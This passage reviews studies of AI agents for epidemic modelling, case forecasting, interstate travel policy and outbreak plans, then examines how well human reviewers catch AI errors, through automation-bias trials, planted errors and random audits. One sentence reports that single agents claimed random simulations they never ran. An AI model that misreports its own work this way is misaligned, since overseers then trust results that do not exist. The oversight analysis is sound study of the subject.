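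The team ran the system 20 times on each of five theoretical questions about epidemics in networks. All 100 runs produced a complete manuscript. Human experts counted a run as a success only if its conclusion was scientifically correct and supported by its own simulations, and on average 79% of runs passed. The rate was about 90% on the two questions the developers had used while building the system, and between 65% and 80% on the three new ones. About one in five manuscripts therefore looked as finished as the others but reached a wrong or unsupported conclusion.

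The team also ran single agents with the same tools and equivalent instructions. Five reviewers, four of them PhD students in network science, scored a sample of the manuscripts out of 10, and so did GPT-4o.

| System | Task success | Human score | GPT-4o's score | Tokens per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpidemIQs | 79% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 870,000 |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1 | 22% | 5.1 | 8.0 | 312,000 |
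| Single agent, o3 | 26% | 5.7 | 8.4 | 165,000 |

The wide gap in task success is surprising, because a modelling study is a series of dependent steps, and teams of agents did badly on a task of that kind in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The extra computing may explain part of the gap, but the single agents also made claims that their work didn't support, such as reporting random simulations they never ran. GPT-4o's scores largely didn't reflect these unsupported claims, because it read only the manuscripts, while the human reviewers also inspected the code and output.

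Because of OpenAI's usage policy, fewer than 30% of the o3 runs finished when the questions were about viruses, so the team asked about the spread of memes instead. A health department that depends on a commercial model could run into the same problem during an outbreak.

Even the results that counted as successes deserve a check. One question describes a network in which people have three contacts on average and each case infects four others. It asks what share of the population to vaccinate if only people with exactly ten contacts receive the vaccine. The paper presents 11.25% as the system's successful answer. But an infection is 10/3 times as likely to reach a person with ten contacts as a person with three, and that person could infect nine more people. If f is the vaccinated share of the whole population, then:

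reproduction number = 4 − f × (10/3) × 9 = 4 − 30f

This falls to 1 at 10%, not 11.25%. Assuming that unvaccinated people have only unvaccinated contacts gives the higher figure. The error is small and on the safe side, and simulations run at values well above and well below 11.25% would seem to confirm that answer. But apparently neither the agents nor the experts noticed the wrong assumption.

Another error occurred in a run where an agent wrote its own simulation program. A bug made the first infected people recover before they could infect others, so the simulated outbreak was too small. A second agent noticed that the result disagreed with the theory, but attributed the difference to how contacts changed over time. Samaei and colleagues warn that such a result could lead officials to relax measures too early. By their count, about 60% of failures came from errors in logic or method and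 about 30% from convenient but wrong assumptions, while algebra mistakes were rare.

### Forecasting next week's cases

EpidemIQs handles theoretical questions, so its results cannot be checked against later case counts. *Beyond Curve Fitting* (Chae, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real counts of hand, foot and mouth disease, a common infection in young children.

They use two agents. The first reads the school calendar, weather data, government bulletins and clinical guidelines, and sums them up in a score from −1 (conditions that suppress the disease) to 1 (conditions that favour it). The second agent combines this score with past case counts. It gives a forecast for the next week and an uncertainty rating u between 0 and 1. An ordinary formula then sets the spread of the forecast:

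standard deviation = forecast × recent volatility × (1 + u)

If the forecast is 20 cases, recent volatility is 0.4 and u is 0.5, the standard deviation is 12. A statistical distribution for counts turns this into a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true number of cases nine times out of ten. *Interval coverage* is the share of weeks in which the true number falls within the interval.

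The tests covered 33 weeks at a hospital in Lishui, China, and 90 weeks of hospital admissions in Hong Kong. The errors below are the average number of cases by which each forecast missed.

| Forecaster | Lishui: error | Lishui: coverage | Hong Kong: error | Hong Kong: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on Qwen3 | 4.12 | 100% | 3.95 | 91% |
| Agents on GPT-5.1 | 4.42 | 85% | 3.49 | 88% |
| Agents on DeepSeek | 5.63 | 94% | 4.32 | 90% |
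| TimesFM | 3.97 | 94% | 3.67 | 86% |
| XGBoost | 4.35 | 26% | 3.49 | 34% |

TimesFM is a general model for forecasting numbers over time, and XGBoost is an older machine learning method. The paper's text reports that the Qwen3 agents had the lowest average error in Lishui, but its results show that TimesFM did slightly better. The agents' advantage over XGBoost is in their intervals, and TimesFM shares it.

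Intervals with 85% coverage miss about 8 weeks a year, while intervals with true 90% coverage would miss about 5. If a hospital staffs its children's ward for the top of the interval, it will have too few nurses in some of those extra weeks. However, 33 weeks are too few to establish that the GPT-5.1 agents' intervals are too narrow. They missed 5 of the 33, and if the weeks are independent, intervals with true 90% coverage would miss 5 or more about 23% of the time.

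Nor is 100% coverage better than 90%. A perfect 90% interval would contain all 33 counts only about 3% of the time, so the Qwen3 agents' intervals were probably too wide. Anyone can reach full coverage by forecasting between zero and a thousand cases every week. Forecasters therefore also use scores that penalise width. For a 90% interval, one such score is:

interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the true count falls outside

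A lower interval score is better. If the true count is 20, an interval from 10 to 25 scores 15 and one from 0 to 100 scores 100. On a related score that uses the whole forecast distribution, other general time-series models beat the best agents by 1.79 to 2.32 in Lishui and by 1.71 to 2.08 in Hong Kong.

The extra information improved the forecasts in Lishui, where the average error rose from 4.12 to 4.62 when the team removed the first agent. When they kept that agent but removed its school calendar, the error rose to 6.70 and coverage fell to 52%. This was worse than having no first agent because the second agent acted on the first agent's misleading score. An agency would need to make sure that a missing calendar file stops the forecast or removes the score.

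Chae and colleagues also present the score as an explanation that officials can inspect, but their case study from July 8, 2024 gives reason to doubt this. Cases had risen from 6 to 42 in four weeks, and the summer holidays had just begun. The agents on Qwen3 and GPT-5.1 both gave conditions a score of −0.4 but forecast 35 and 48 cases. The agent on DeepSeek gave the score for the strongest suppression, −0.6, but forecast 46. The actual number was 25. An official who saw only the scores could not have told which forecast would be highest. GPT-5.1 left the holidays out of the next week's forecast because it followed a rule in its instructions that events take a week to affect the counts.

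(The paper also gives 19 as the highest weekly count at the Lishui hospital in the test period, which doesn't fit with 42 or 25 in July. Either one of the figures is wrong or the case study uses other data.)

### Timing travel between states

*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each US state an agent that recommends measures for arrivals from other states. The study uses daily records of COVID-19 cases, deaths and travel from April 12 to December 31, 2020.

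The system first fits a transmission model to each state's cases, deaths and recoveries. The model divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious, quarantined, recovered and dead, and moves people between groups and between states each day. Each agent receives the current numbers for its own state and others, and the expected number of travellers. The agents exchange messages about risks and plans, and each then proposes a travel schedule for the next six weeks. The simulator applies the schedules, and the agents receive the resulting numbers for the next round.

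The main policy changes only when people travel. If 10,000 people a week would have arrived from a neighbouring state over eight weeks, the agent might allow 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth, but the total would still be 80,000.

In a test with Arizona, Mississippi, New Mexico, Texas and Virginia, this cut infections by 25.7% and deaths by 34.0% compared with what really happened. The fall in infections ranged from about 10% in states that already had strict measures to 63.7% in the state that gained most. A schedule based on expert rules also beat the real outcome, though by less, and a random schedule did worse. With 20 states, the agents' policies prevented more than 2.6 million infections and 25,000 deaths in the simulation. (The abstract gives overall reductions of 39.0% in infections and 27.0% in deaths, which probably refer to the larger test.)

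These effects are large for a policy that cancels no journeys, but the test gave the agents advantages a real adviser would lack. Their instructions included the average daily arrivals for the coming six weeks, taken from the travel records, although nobody in April 2020 knew how many people would travel in May. They also received the number of people exposed but not yet ill, which no health department can count. Everyone in the simulation also travelled exactly when the schedule allowed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect compliance and political limits would change the results.

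The simulator may also exaggerate the importance of travel. It gives each state a single transmission rate for the whole period of almost nine months, during which people put on masks, went back to work and gathered for holidays. If those changes affected infections, the fitted model may attribute their effects to travel, which is one of the few things in it that vary from day to day.

The comparisons didn't include the same set of agents without messages between them, so the results don't show how much the coordination contributed. The comparisons also left out an ordinary optimisation program, which could search thousands of schedules in the same simulator and might find a better one at less cost.

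A second policy gives a better argument for coordination. Each agent could halve arrivals from one risky state for two weeks, but some of the people turned away went to other states instead. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. This diversion disappeared when all the agents restricted the same state, but they didn't always agree. Real governments face the same problem, and they could at least use a shared simulation to spot it before they act.

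The paper's longest forecast deserves the least weight. It projects that infections would be 47–53% lower and deaths 58–62% lower after 180 days. The team calculated this by taking the average daily increase over the last 14 days of 2020 and repeating it every day for six months. This assumes that the winter wave would continue unchanged until June 2021, but much of the population received a vaccine during those months.

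### Drafting the response plan

Once officials have chosen a strategy, somebody must turn it into tasks, each with a deadline and someone responsible. *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for doing this, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city's disease control centre. A language model identifies the disease from a short outbreak report, and a program looks up the official actions for it in a database of eight diseases. The model then checks which conditions for action the report meets and writes a task list. For a dengue case, one task requires the district's disease control staff to trace, within 24 hours, the patient's movements over the 14 days before the illness began.

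The team tested it with 25 public health professionals and 16 invented scenarios. Three experts scored each plan by the share of required actions it included.

| Method | Completeness | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People working by hand | 68.7% | 24.5 minutes |
| EpiPlanAgent, first draft | 78.0% | 1.8 minutes |
| EpiPlanAgent, after feedback | 82.4% | 1.5 minutes |

The fairer comparison is between the first two rows, a gain of 9.3 points, because the last row includes a round of simulated expert feedback that the people working by hand apparently didn't get. The time for the last row also seems to leave out the first draft. Adding the two gives 3.3 minutes, still a saving of about 87%. (The abstract puts the saving at 93.9% and the conclusion at 61.8%. Only the first matches the times reported.)

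The scoring favours the system too. The experts' checklist and much of the database came from national guidelines, so the test measures how well the system reproduces official instructions. That is useful, but it isn't the same as planning well. A plan with 82.4% of the required actions omits more than one in six, and a missing isolation order lowers the score no more than a missing form. The score also doesn't penalise actions that are unnecessary or that the district lacks the staff to carry out.

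The other main limit, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the database can't supply actions for a new disease. Officials most need advice when a pathogen is new, and a faithful copy of the guidelines is less useful when they don't fit the outbreak.

### The behaviour that a simulation assumes

A policy that succeeds in a simulation has passed a test against that simulation's assumptions, and the least certain of these is usually how people will behave. Suppose each case of some infection leads to 1.6 others, half of them through contacts at school. If the schools close, children will meet some of the same friends elsewhere. Let s be the share of school contacts that move to homes, parks and shopping centres:

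reproduction number with schools closed = 1.6 − 0.8 × (1 − s)

If no contacts move elsewhere when schools close (s = 0), the reproduction number falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If half of them move, the number is 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing even with schools shut. Closing schools shrinks the outbreak only if fewer than a quarter of the contacts move. An agent could test a hundred closure plans in a simulator that sets s to zero and correctly choose the best one, but still not learn whether any of them would work.

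Some researchers hope to replace such fixed assumptions with language models that simulate how the public behaves. In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) gave simulated people the health beliefs of real participants in an outbreak game at a university in Baghdad. In the game, staying in quarantine for a day earned 5 points and gave full protection, while going out earned 10 or 15 points but risked infection. In the simulation, a language model made this choice for each person every day.

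The infection curve depended on which language model made the choices. With Llama 3 70B, people stayed in quarantine longer, and the peak was lower and later than with Nemotron 120B. The team did only one full run with each model, so part of the difference may be due to chance. Chance is a greater concern for Nemotron, whose choices varied a good deal when the team repeated the same situation, while Llama nearly always made the same choice. A health department that tested a quarantine rule this way could get different advice after switching to another supplier's model.

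The team also told the simulated people that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom, but this made almost no difference. Quarantine peaked on the sixth day in all four versions, at 58.5% to 64.6%, and total infections ranged only from 436 to 447. Real countries differed far more during COVID-19. The instructions didn't mention trust in government or the social consequences of breaking rules, so the models may have lacked the information they needed. Either way, an agency can't simulate its own population just by naming the country.

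Like the human players, simulated people who thought the disease was severe were more likely to quarantine. But the strength of the human players' health beliefs also affected how much the cost of quarantine deterred them, and the models didn't reproduce this. This is a serious gap for policy because officials often need to know who will stay at home when it means losing a week's pay. Ferencz and colleagues say the method still needs formal validation before it is used to predict how a particular population will behave. Even models that matched the game perfectly might not predict real behaviour, since the players risked points rather than their wages or health.

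### Forecasts lodged before the outcome

Epidemic forecasters have long known that models look better on past data than on new data. Since 2013, CDC has tested influenza forecasts on new data through an exercise called FluSight. Every week during the flu season, teams from universities, companies and public agencies submit national and state forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In recent seasons, they have mainly forecast hospital admissions over the next few weeks. Each forecast includes intervals as well as a central estimate. CDC combines the forecasts into an *ensemble*, which tends to be more dependable than most of the single models, and later scores the teams against a simple baseline.

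The tests of agents lack this protection. Chae and colleagues let their agents see only data from before each forecast date, which is good practice but doesn't keep later data out of the model's training. GPT-5.1 came out more than a year after the last week of the test, and Hong Kong publishes its case counts, so the training text may include accounts of the outbreaks the agents had to forecast.

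Tests on past data also let developers choose settings after seeing the results. Shi and colleagues found that six-week schedules worked best in their five-state test, while eight-week schedules did better than four-week ones in their 20-state test. A government has to choose the schedule length before the epidemic. Past data are also usually cleaner than the data officials have during an epidemic, because hospitals report late and agencies correct the counts for weeks afterwards.

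FluSight also provides far more evidence than one hospital can. Telling 85% coverage from 90% with reasonable confidence takes about 144 independent forecasts, which is nearly three years of weekly forecasts for one hospital. Forecasting one week ahead for fifty states yields 1,500 forecasts in a 30-week season. These are not fully independent, since flu often rises in neighbouring states together, but they would still distinguish the two coverage levels much sooner. A team that believes its agents can forecast could enter them in FluSight for a season at little cost.

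### What a trial of advice would have to show

There are good reasons to try these systems. EpidemIQs finishes a study in about 20 minutes for $1.57, while its developers estimate that a person would need 38.4 hours. Even if one study in five is wrong, an experienced modeller could use the system to explore ten ideas in an afternoon and then check the most promising one properly. Neighbouring governments undermine one another's measures, and agents that share data could show how this happens. Many health departments have no modeller. In the test of EpiPlanAgent, junior staff produced plans almost as complete as those of senior staff (81.7% against 83.5%), which suggests that such a system could help most where expertise is scarce. But departments without a modeller are also the least able to notice a bug that makes an outbreak look too small.

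Faster drafting helps only if drafting is what delays the decision. EpiPlanAgent saves about 20 minutes, which won't make an outbreak any smaller if a committee then takes three days to approve the plan.

A trial could begin with the agents running silently alongside a department's usual work for a season. Before officials decided how to respond to each outbreak, the agents would record a recommendation and two forecasts, one with the recommended measure and one without it. Staff could later check only the forecast for the option officials chose, but over many outbreaks, officials would take the measure in some and not in others. If the forecasts were accurate in both groups, the agents' comparisons would deserve more trust, though not full trust, because officials tend to act in the outbreaks that look worst, so the two groups would differ.

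Random assignment deals with that problem. Suppose 40 districts take part and 20 of them, chosen at random, receive the agents' advice. The other 20 should have an ordinary forecasting model and the official checklist, because a comparison with no help would show only that some help is better than none. The trial would have to show that the districts with agents acted sooner or chose better measures, and that they then had fewer cases, or fewer days of school closures without more illness. It would also need to count how often districts followed wrong advice.

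Forty districts may still be too few, because a single large outbreak in one of them could outweigh the results from all the others. A randomised trial of travel restrictions between states is hardly possible, because one state's policy changes infections in the others. The best available test would be to publish the simulator's forecasts at the start of the next epidemic, including its assumptions about how many people will comply, and compare them with what people actually do.

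## What human review can and cannot catch

Almost every system described so far ends with human review. NCDC's experts check Health Sentinel's events, registrars read the reports a coding model passes to them, and CDC wants an expert to check what a research agent writes. These reviews protect the public only if the reviewers find the errors. In experiments, doctors who review AI advice use it to correct many of their own mistakes, but they also accept some wrong advice that makes their decisions worse.

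### What a reviewer needs

The invented draft alert from earlier reads, "Officials have identified 11 measles cases, and the risk of further spread is high". Nothing in that sentence shows that the number came from a newspaper story about eleven children with a rash. To find the error, a reviewer has to open the story. Finding and translating it takes perhaps six minutes, compared with a few seconds to read the alert. The reviewer also needs to know that several childhood infections cause fever and a rash, or they may mistake eleven sick children for eleven measles cases. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop the alert. If the director has promised it to the minister by noon and a junior analyst can only add comments, it may go out uncorrected even if the analyst finds the error.

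Outbreaks make human review harder. In the first week, analysts have more to read than usual and fewer reliable sources to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), older research from aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to.

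### Errors that never reach the reviewer

Reviewers can't correct a decision to hide something from them. *EpiLens* (2026), which describes a tool for sorting epidemiology papers, warns that the tool's labels can determine which studies people treat as absent. If the labels only set the reading order, a wrongly included paper mostly just takes some time to check, but if they remove papers from the list, reviewers never see the ones wrongly excluded.

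For a news screen with a human review stage:

share of outbreaks found = filter's recall × reviewers' recall

If the filter passes 90 of 100 real outbreak stories and reviewers recognise 95% of those, the agency finds about 86. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 90. Only a better filter, or a source that bypasses it, can recover the other ten.

A reviewer can also miss details left out of a document, but can find them by opening the source. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, raters compared AI summaries with the calls about heart attack patients and described more missing details, such as laboratory tests and relevant history, than outright inaccuracies. Someone who read only the summaries would have had little reason to suspect that a test result was missing.

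*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real requests for advice that general doctors had sent to specialists. Over 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed.

Checking a draft against its source can't catch errors in the source. If a laboratory reports a false positive, the draft will match the laboratory's report. Reviewing reports one at a time also misses patterns across them. If a model leaves out one in ten cases from a single district, each report will still look plausible, and the omission will show up only when somebody compares the district's totals with another record.

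### Two thousand outputs a week

Suppose a system produces 2,000 coded records or short summaries a week and 5% of them are wrong. The number of errors that remain after review is:

errors left = outputs × error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

Reviewers who catch 80% of the 100 errors miss 20, and those who catch 40% miss 60. The table adds invented but plausible times. In close review, the reviewer opens the source, while in quick review they read only the output. The table assumes that doing an item by hand or redoing a rejected one takes nine minutes, that staff working by hand get 2% of items wrong, and that reviewers never reject a correct output.

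| | By hand | Close review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per item | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Hours on all 2,000 items | 300 | 200 | 50 |
| Hours redoing rejected items | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Total hours | 300 | 212 | 56 |
| Hours saved | 0 | 88 | 244 |
| Errors left | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Compared with manual work, close review saves 29% of the labour and halves the errors, while quick review saves 81% of the labour but leaves 50% more errors. An agency that reports the 244 hours from quick review alongside the 20 errors from close review misstates the results, because neither kind of review achieves both.

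Close review would also eliminate the saving if it took a little over eight and a half minutes an item, at which point staff might as well do the work themselves.

A more accurate model can lead to more published errors if reviewers become less careful. Suppose an agency reviews 2,000 model outputs a week, and an upgrade cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake, so they read faster and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. The number of errors the agency publishes each week then rises from 20 to 24.

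In practice, doctors seem to vary a good deal in how closely they review AI-written notes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI to write up their consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of their documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. Some of that difference could reflect preferences in style, since about half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

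### Experiments with wrong advice

The most direct test of automation bias with a language model is a randomised trial in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out its protocol. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

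*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports that physicians scored 84.9% on average when ChatGPT's advice was unaltered and 73.3% when the advice was flawed in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The fall was probably even larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

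The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. An agency would hope for far fewer errors than three in six, but rare errors may be harder to catch because reviewers come to trust the system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up radiologists' trust in a simulated AI product for reading mammograms. The 27 radiologists received correct suggestions on the first ten images, but 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so senior reviewers should catch more of an AI's errors but may still miss many.

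Other studies report much smaller effects, partly because they use different counting methods. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a wrong judgement after seeing the advice in 29. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

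*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a loss of accuracy with AI in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the model was wrong in just 120 of those observations, and 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, about one for every ten wrong predictions. An agency needs to know what share of wrong outputs its reviewers accept, because the share of all outputs will look reassuring whenever the model is usually right.

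Reviewers also reject good advice. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study with 101 US physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. AI improved their plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations it had made and scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the AI's. In a health department, an analyst might similarly delete a correct warning from a draft because it seems excessive.

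No published experiment appears to have tested this on public health staff. The direction of the effect would probably be the same for them, but the size may differ, because trial participants typically read six to twenty cases in one sitting, while an agency's reviewer may read hundreds of outputs a week for years.

There is also little evidence from everyday medical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, found that a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians weren't simply adopting its content. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show what physicians would do with a wrong assessment.

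Asking people how they would react to an AI answer is a poor substitute for observing how they do react. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, one trainee general practitioner said "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it", but three participants recalled cases in which an AI answer might have swayed them strongly.

### Citations and explanations

Showing reviewers the source helps them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned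 23 right ones.

When the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they judged that no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one citation seemed to support it. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably notice when this happened.

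The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been to harder questions. The study also didn't test answers without citations. Still, the result is a warning for any agency that reviews answers only by checking that each sentence has a link.

Explanations can help or hurt, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

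| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed wrong advice with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The list of five options did worst at protecting readers from wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth option. An outbreak tool that lists five likely diseases could have the same effect when the real cause is new.

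Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain, and Spitzer and colleagues argue that it helps physicians spot errors. The last column offers limited support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on one more case in twenty when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The step-by-step group included only four wrong diagnoses, too few to show much about how well reasoning exposes errors.

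*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Training and warnings

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. A training certificate is therefore not enough evidence that someone can review AI output safely. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced the harm.

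Warnings about particular outputs have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, where three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations again contained errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and an accuracy rating with a traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

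The trial tested the two cues together, so either might be responsible for the gain. If all the models make the same mistake, the traffic light will be green, and reviewers may check less than they would have without it.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

In *independent double reading*, two people review the same item without seeing each other's decision. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are independent, 4 of the 100 errors remain. But two close readings of all 2,000 items take 400 hours, which is more than doing the work by hand. Double reading therefore makes sense for a few high-stakes documents, or for a sample used to measure how well people review. If one reader finds 40 errors in the sample and the other finds 32 of those 40, the second reader's estimated catch rate is about 80%. The true rate is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everybody to find.

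The second reader should ideally work from the source before seeing the AI's output, so that a fluent draft doesn't influence the result.

*Planted errors* measure the catch rate more directly. Over a month, a supervisor puts 50 outputs with deliberate errors into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 20, the catch rate is about 40%, with a plausible range of 28% to 54%, which rules out a rate of 80%.

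When a supervisor plants errors to test reviewers, the errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, such as "confirmed" in place of "suspected". An obvious error, like a case of measles in a 200-year-old patient, will make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. Software must block every planted item from publication, or the test could cause a false alert.

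### Random audits and the rule of three

An audit takes a random sample of outputs that have already been through review and checks each one carefully against its source. If the audit finds no errors, the agency still can't conclude that there are none. The *rule of three* gives the limit. If a share p of all items is wrong, the chance that n random items contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

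(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because an error rate of 1% would produce a clean sample of that size only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). The upper limit rises to about 1.6% if the audit finds one error and about 2.6% if it finds three.

The rule assumes that the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, the limit for a clean sample rises from 1% to 1.25%. The sample must also be random, because staff who choose the items may pick short ones or ones they remember.

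It also helps to record the type of each error. Ten misspelt street names and ten missing laboratory results give the same error rate, but the missing results should worry a health department much more. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, invented content and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

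The agency needs a separate audit of the items that the system rejected, and here the same arithmetic is much less comforting. Suppose a news filter discards 50,000 stories a week:

| Discarded stories audited, none relevant | Upper limit on the share missed | Relevant stories the filter could still be losing each week |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

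Reviewing the 30,000 stories in the last row would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. A random audit can therefore show that a filter isn't failing badly, but not that it loses almost nothing. *EpiLens* recommends checking performance separately in different parts of a collection, which helps if an agency already suspects where the losses are. For example, reviewing 300 discarded Assamese stories tests the Assamese classifier much better than reviewing 300 discarded stories from all languages.

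An agency also needs reports that never pass through the filter. At a conference on November 12, 2026, Henry Walke, who directs CDC's Office of Readiness and Response, said that sometimes a clinician calls CDC about an emergency room patient with signs of Ebola, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. If nobody answers these calls because the agency expects the software to find outbreaks, the agency loses one of its few checks on the filter.

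### A route back to manual work

Audits are useful only if a bad result leads to action. An agency could decide in advance that a task returns to manual work if an audit finds more than 3% of outputs wrong, or if reviewers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors. Setting the limits beforehand matters because everyone will have reasons to keep the system running during an outbreak.

The agency also needs enough staff to do the work by hand. In the earlier example, quick review takes 56 hours a week. If the agency has cut its staff to match, they can do about 370 items a week by hand, fewer than one in five. It would need a list of which items to do first, such as those involving severe diseases or districts with no recent cases, and an agreement to borrow staff. Reviewers also need practice, so each could do a small batch by hand every month, which would also provide an independent check on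 the model.

### Should people read everything?

At the November conference, officials from three US health bodies argued for keeping human judgement central. Walke called for continued investment in the workforce as well as in new tools. Saum Ghosh of the Food and Drug Administration warned against chasing "the next shiny object". Deena Disraelly of the Department of Health and Human Services said that experienced people still mainly decide whether to wake a state or local official in the middle of the night. None of them opposed the technology, and they spoke from experience rather than presenting test results.

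The argument against reviewing everything is that it uses up the time AI was supposed to save. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients give this some support. New York University researchers found that AI drafts saved about 20 seconds a reply, which reviewing and editing might offset, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. Timothy Burdick, a physician on that team, said in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI time saver or time drain* that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend longer than it would take to write one from scratch. He still expects that physician oversight will always be necessary. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of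 the field, reports that most published estimates of time saved come from controlled tasks, so the saving in ordinary work could be larger or smaller.

A stronger argument against full review is that if reviewers make a good system less accurate on average, it is hard to justify paying them to read everything. GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, and many systems alone beat the assisted physicians in Wu and colleagues'. But those studies used written cases with the relevant facts already collected. In an outbreak, someone may have to phone the hospital to learn that two samples are still pending. Average accuracy also gives little weight to a rare false alert that closes schools.

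In Disraelly's example, a department wakes an official a few times a year, so a person can examine every such decision without meaningfully reducing the savings. For the 2,000 routine weekly outputs, reading a few carefully may be better than reading them all quickly. Suppose the agency can use abstention thresholds and simple rules to pick out the riskiest 200, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. Reviewing those closely takes 20 hours and catches 48 errors, and redoing the faulty outputs takes another 7 hours. Auditing 75 of the remaining 1,800 takes about 8 hours. Together, these steps take 35 hours and leave about 52 errors, compared with 56 hours and 60 errors for quickly reviewing everything.

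That result depends on selecting the right 200 items for review. If the selection were no better than chance, those items would contain only 10 errors, and 92 errors would remain after review. The audit would reveal a poor selection within about a month, because 300 of the unreviewed items should contain about 7 errors if the selection works and about 15 if it doesn't.

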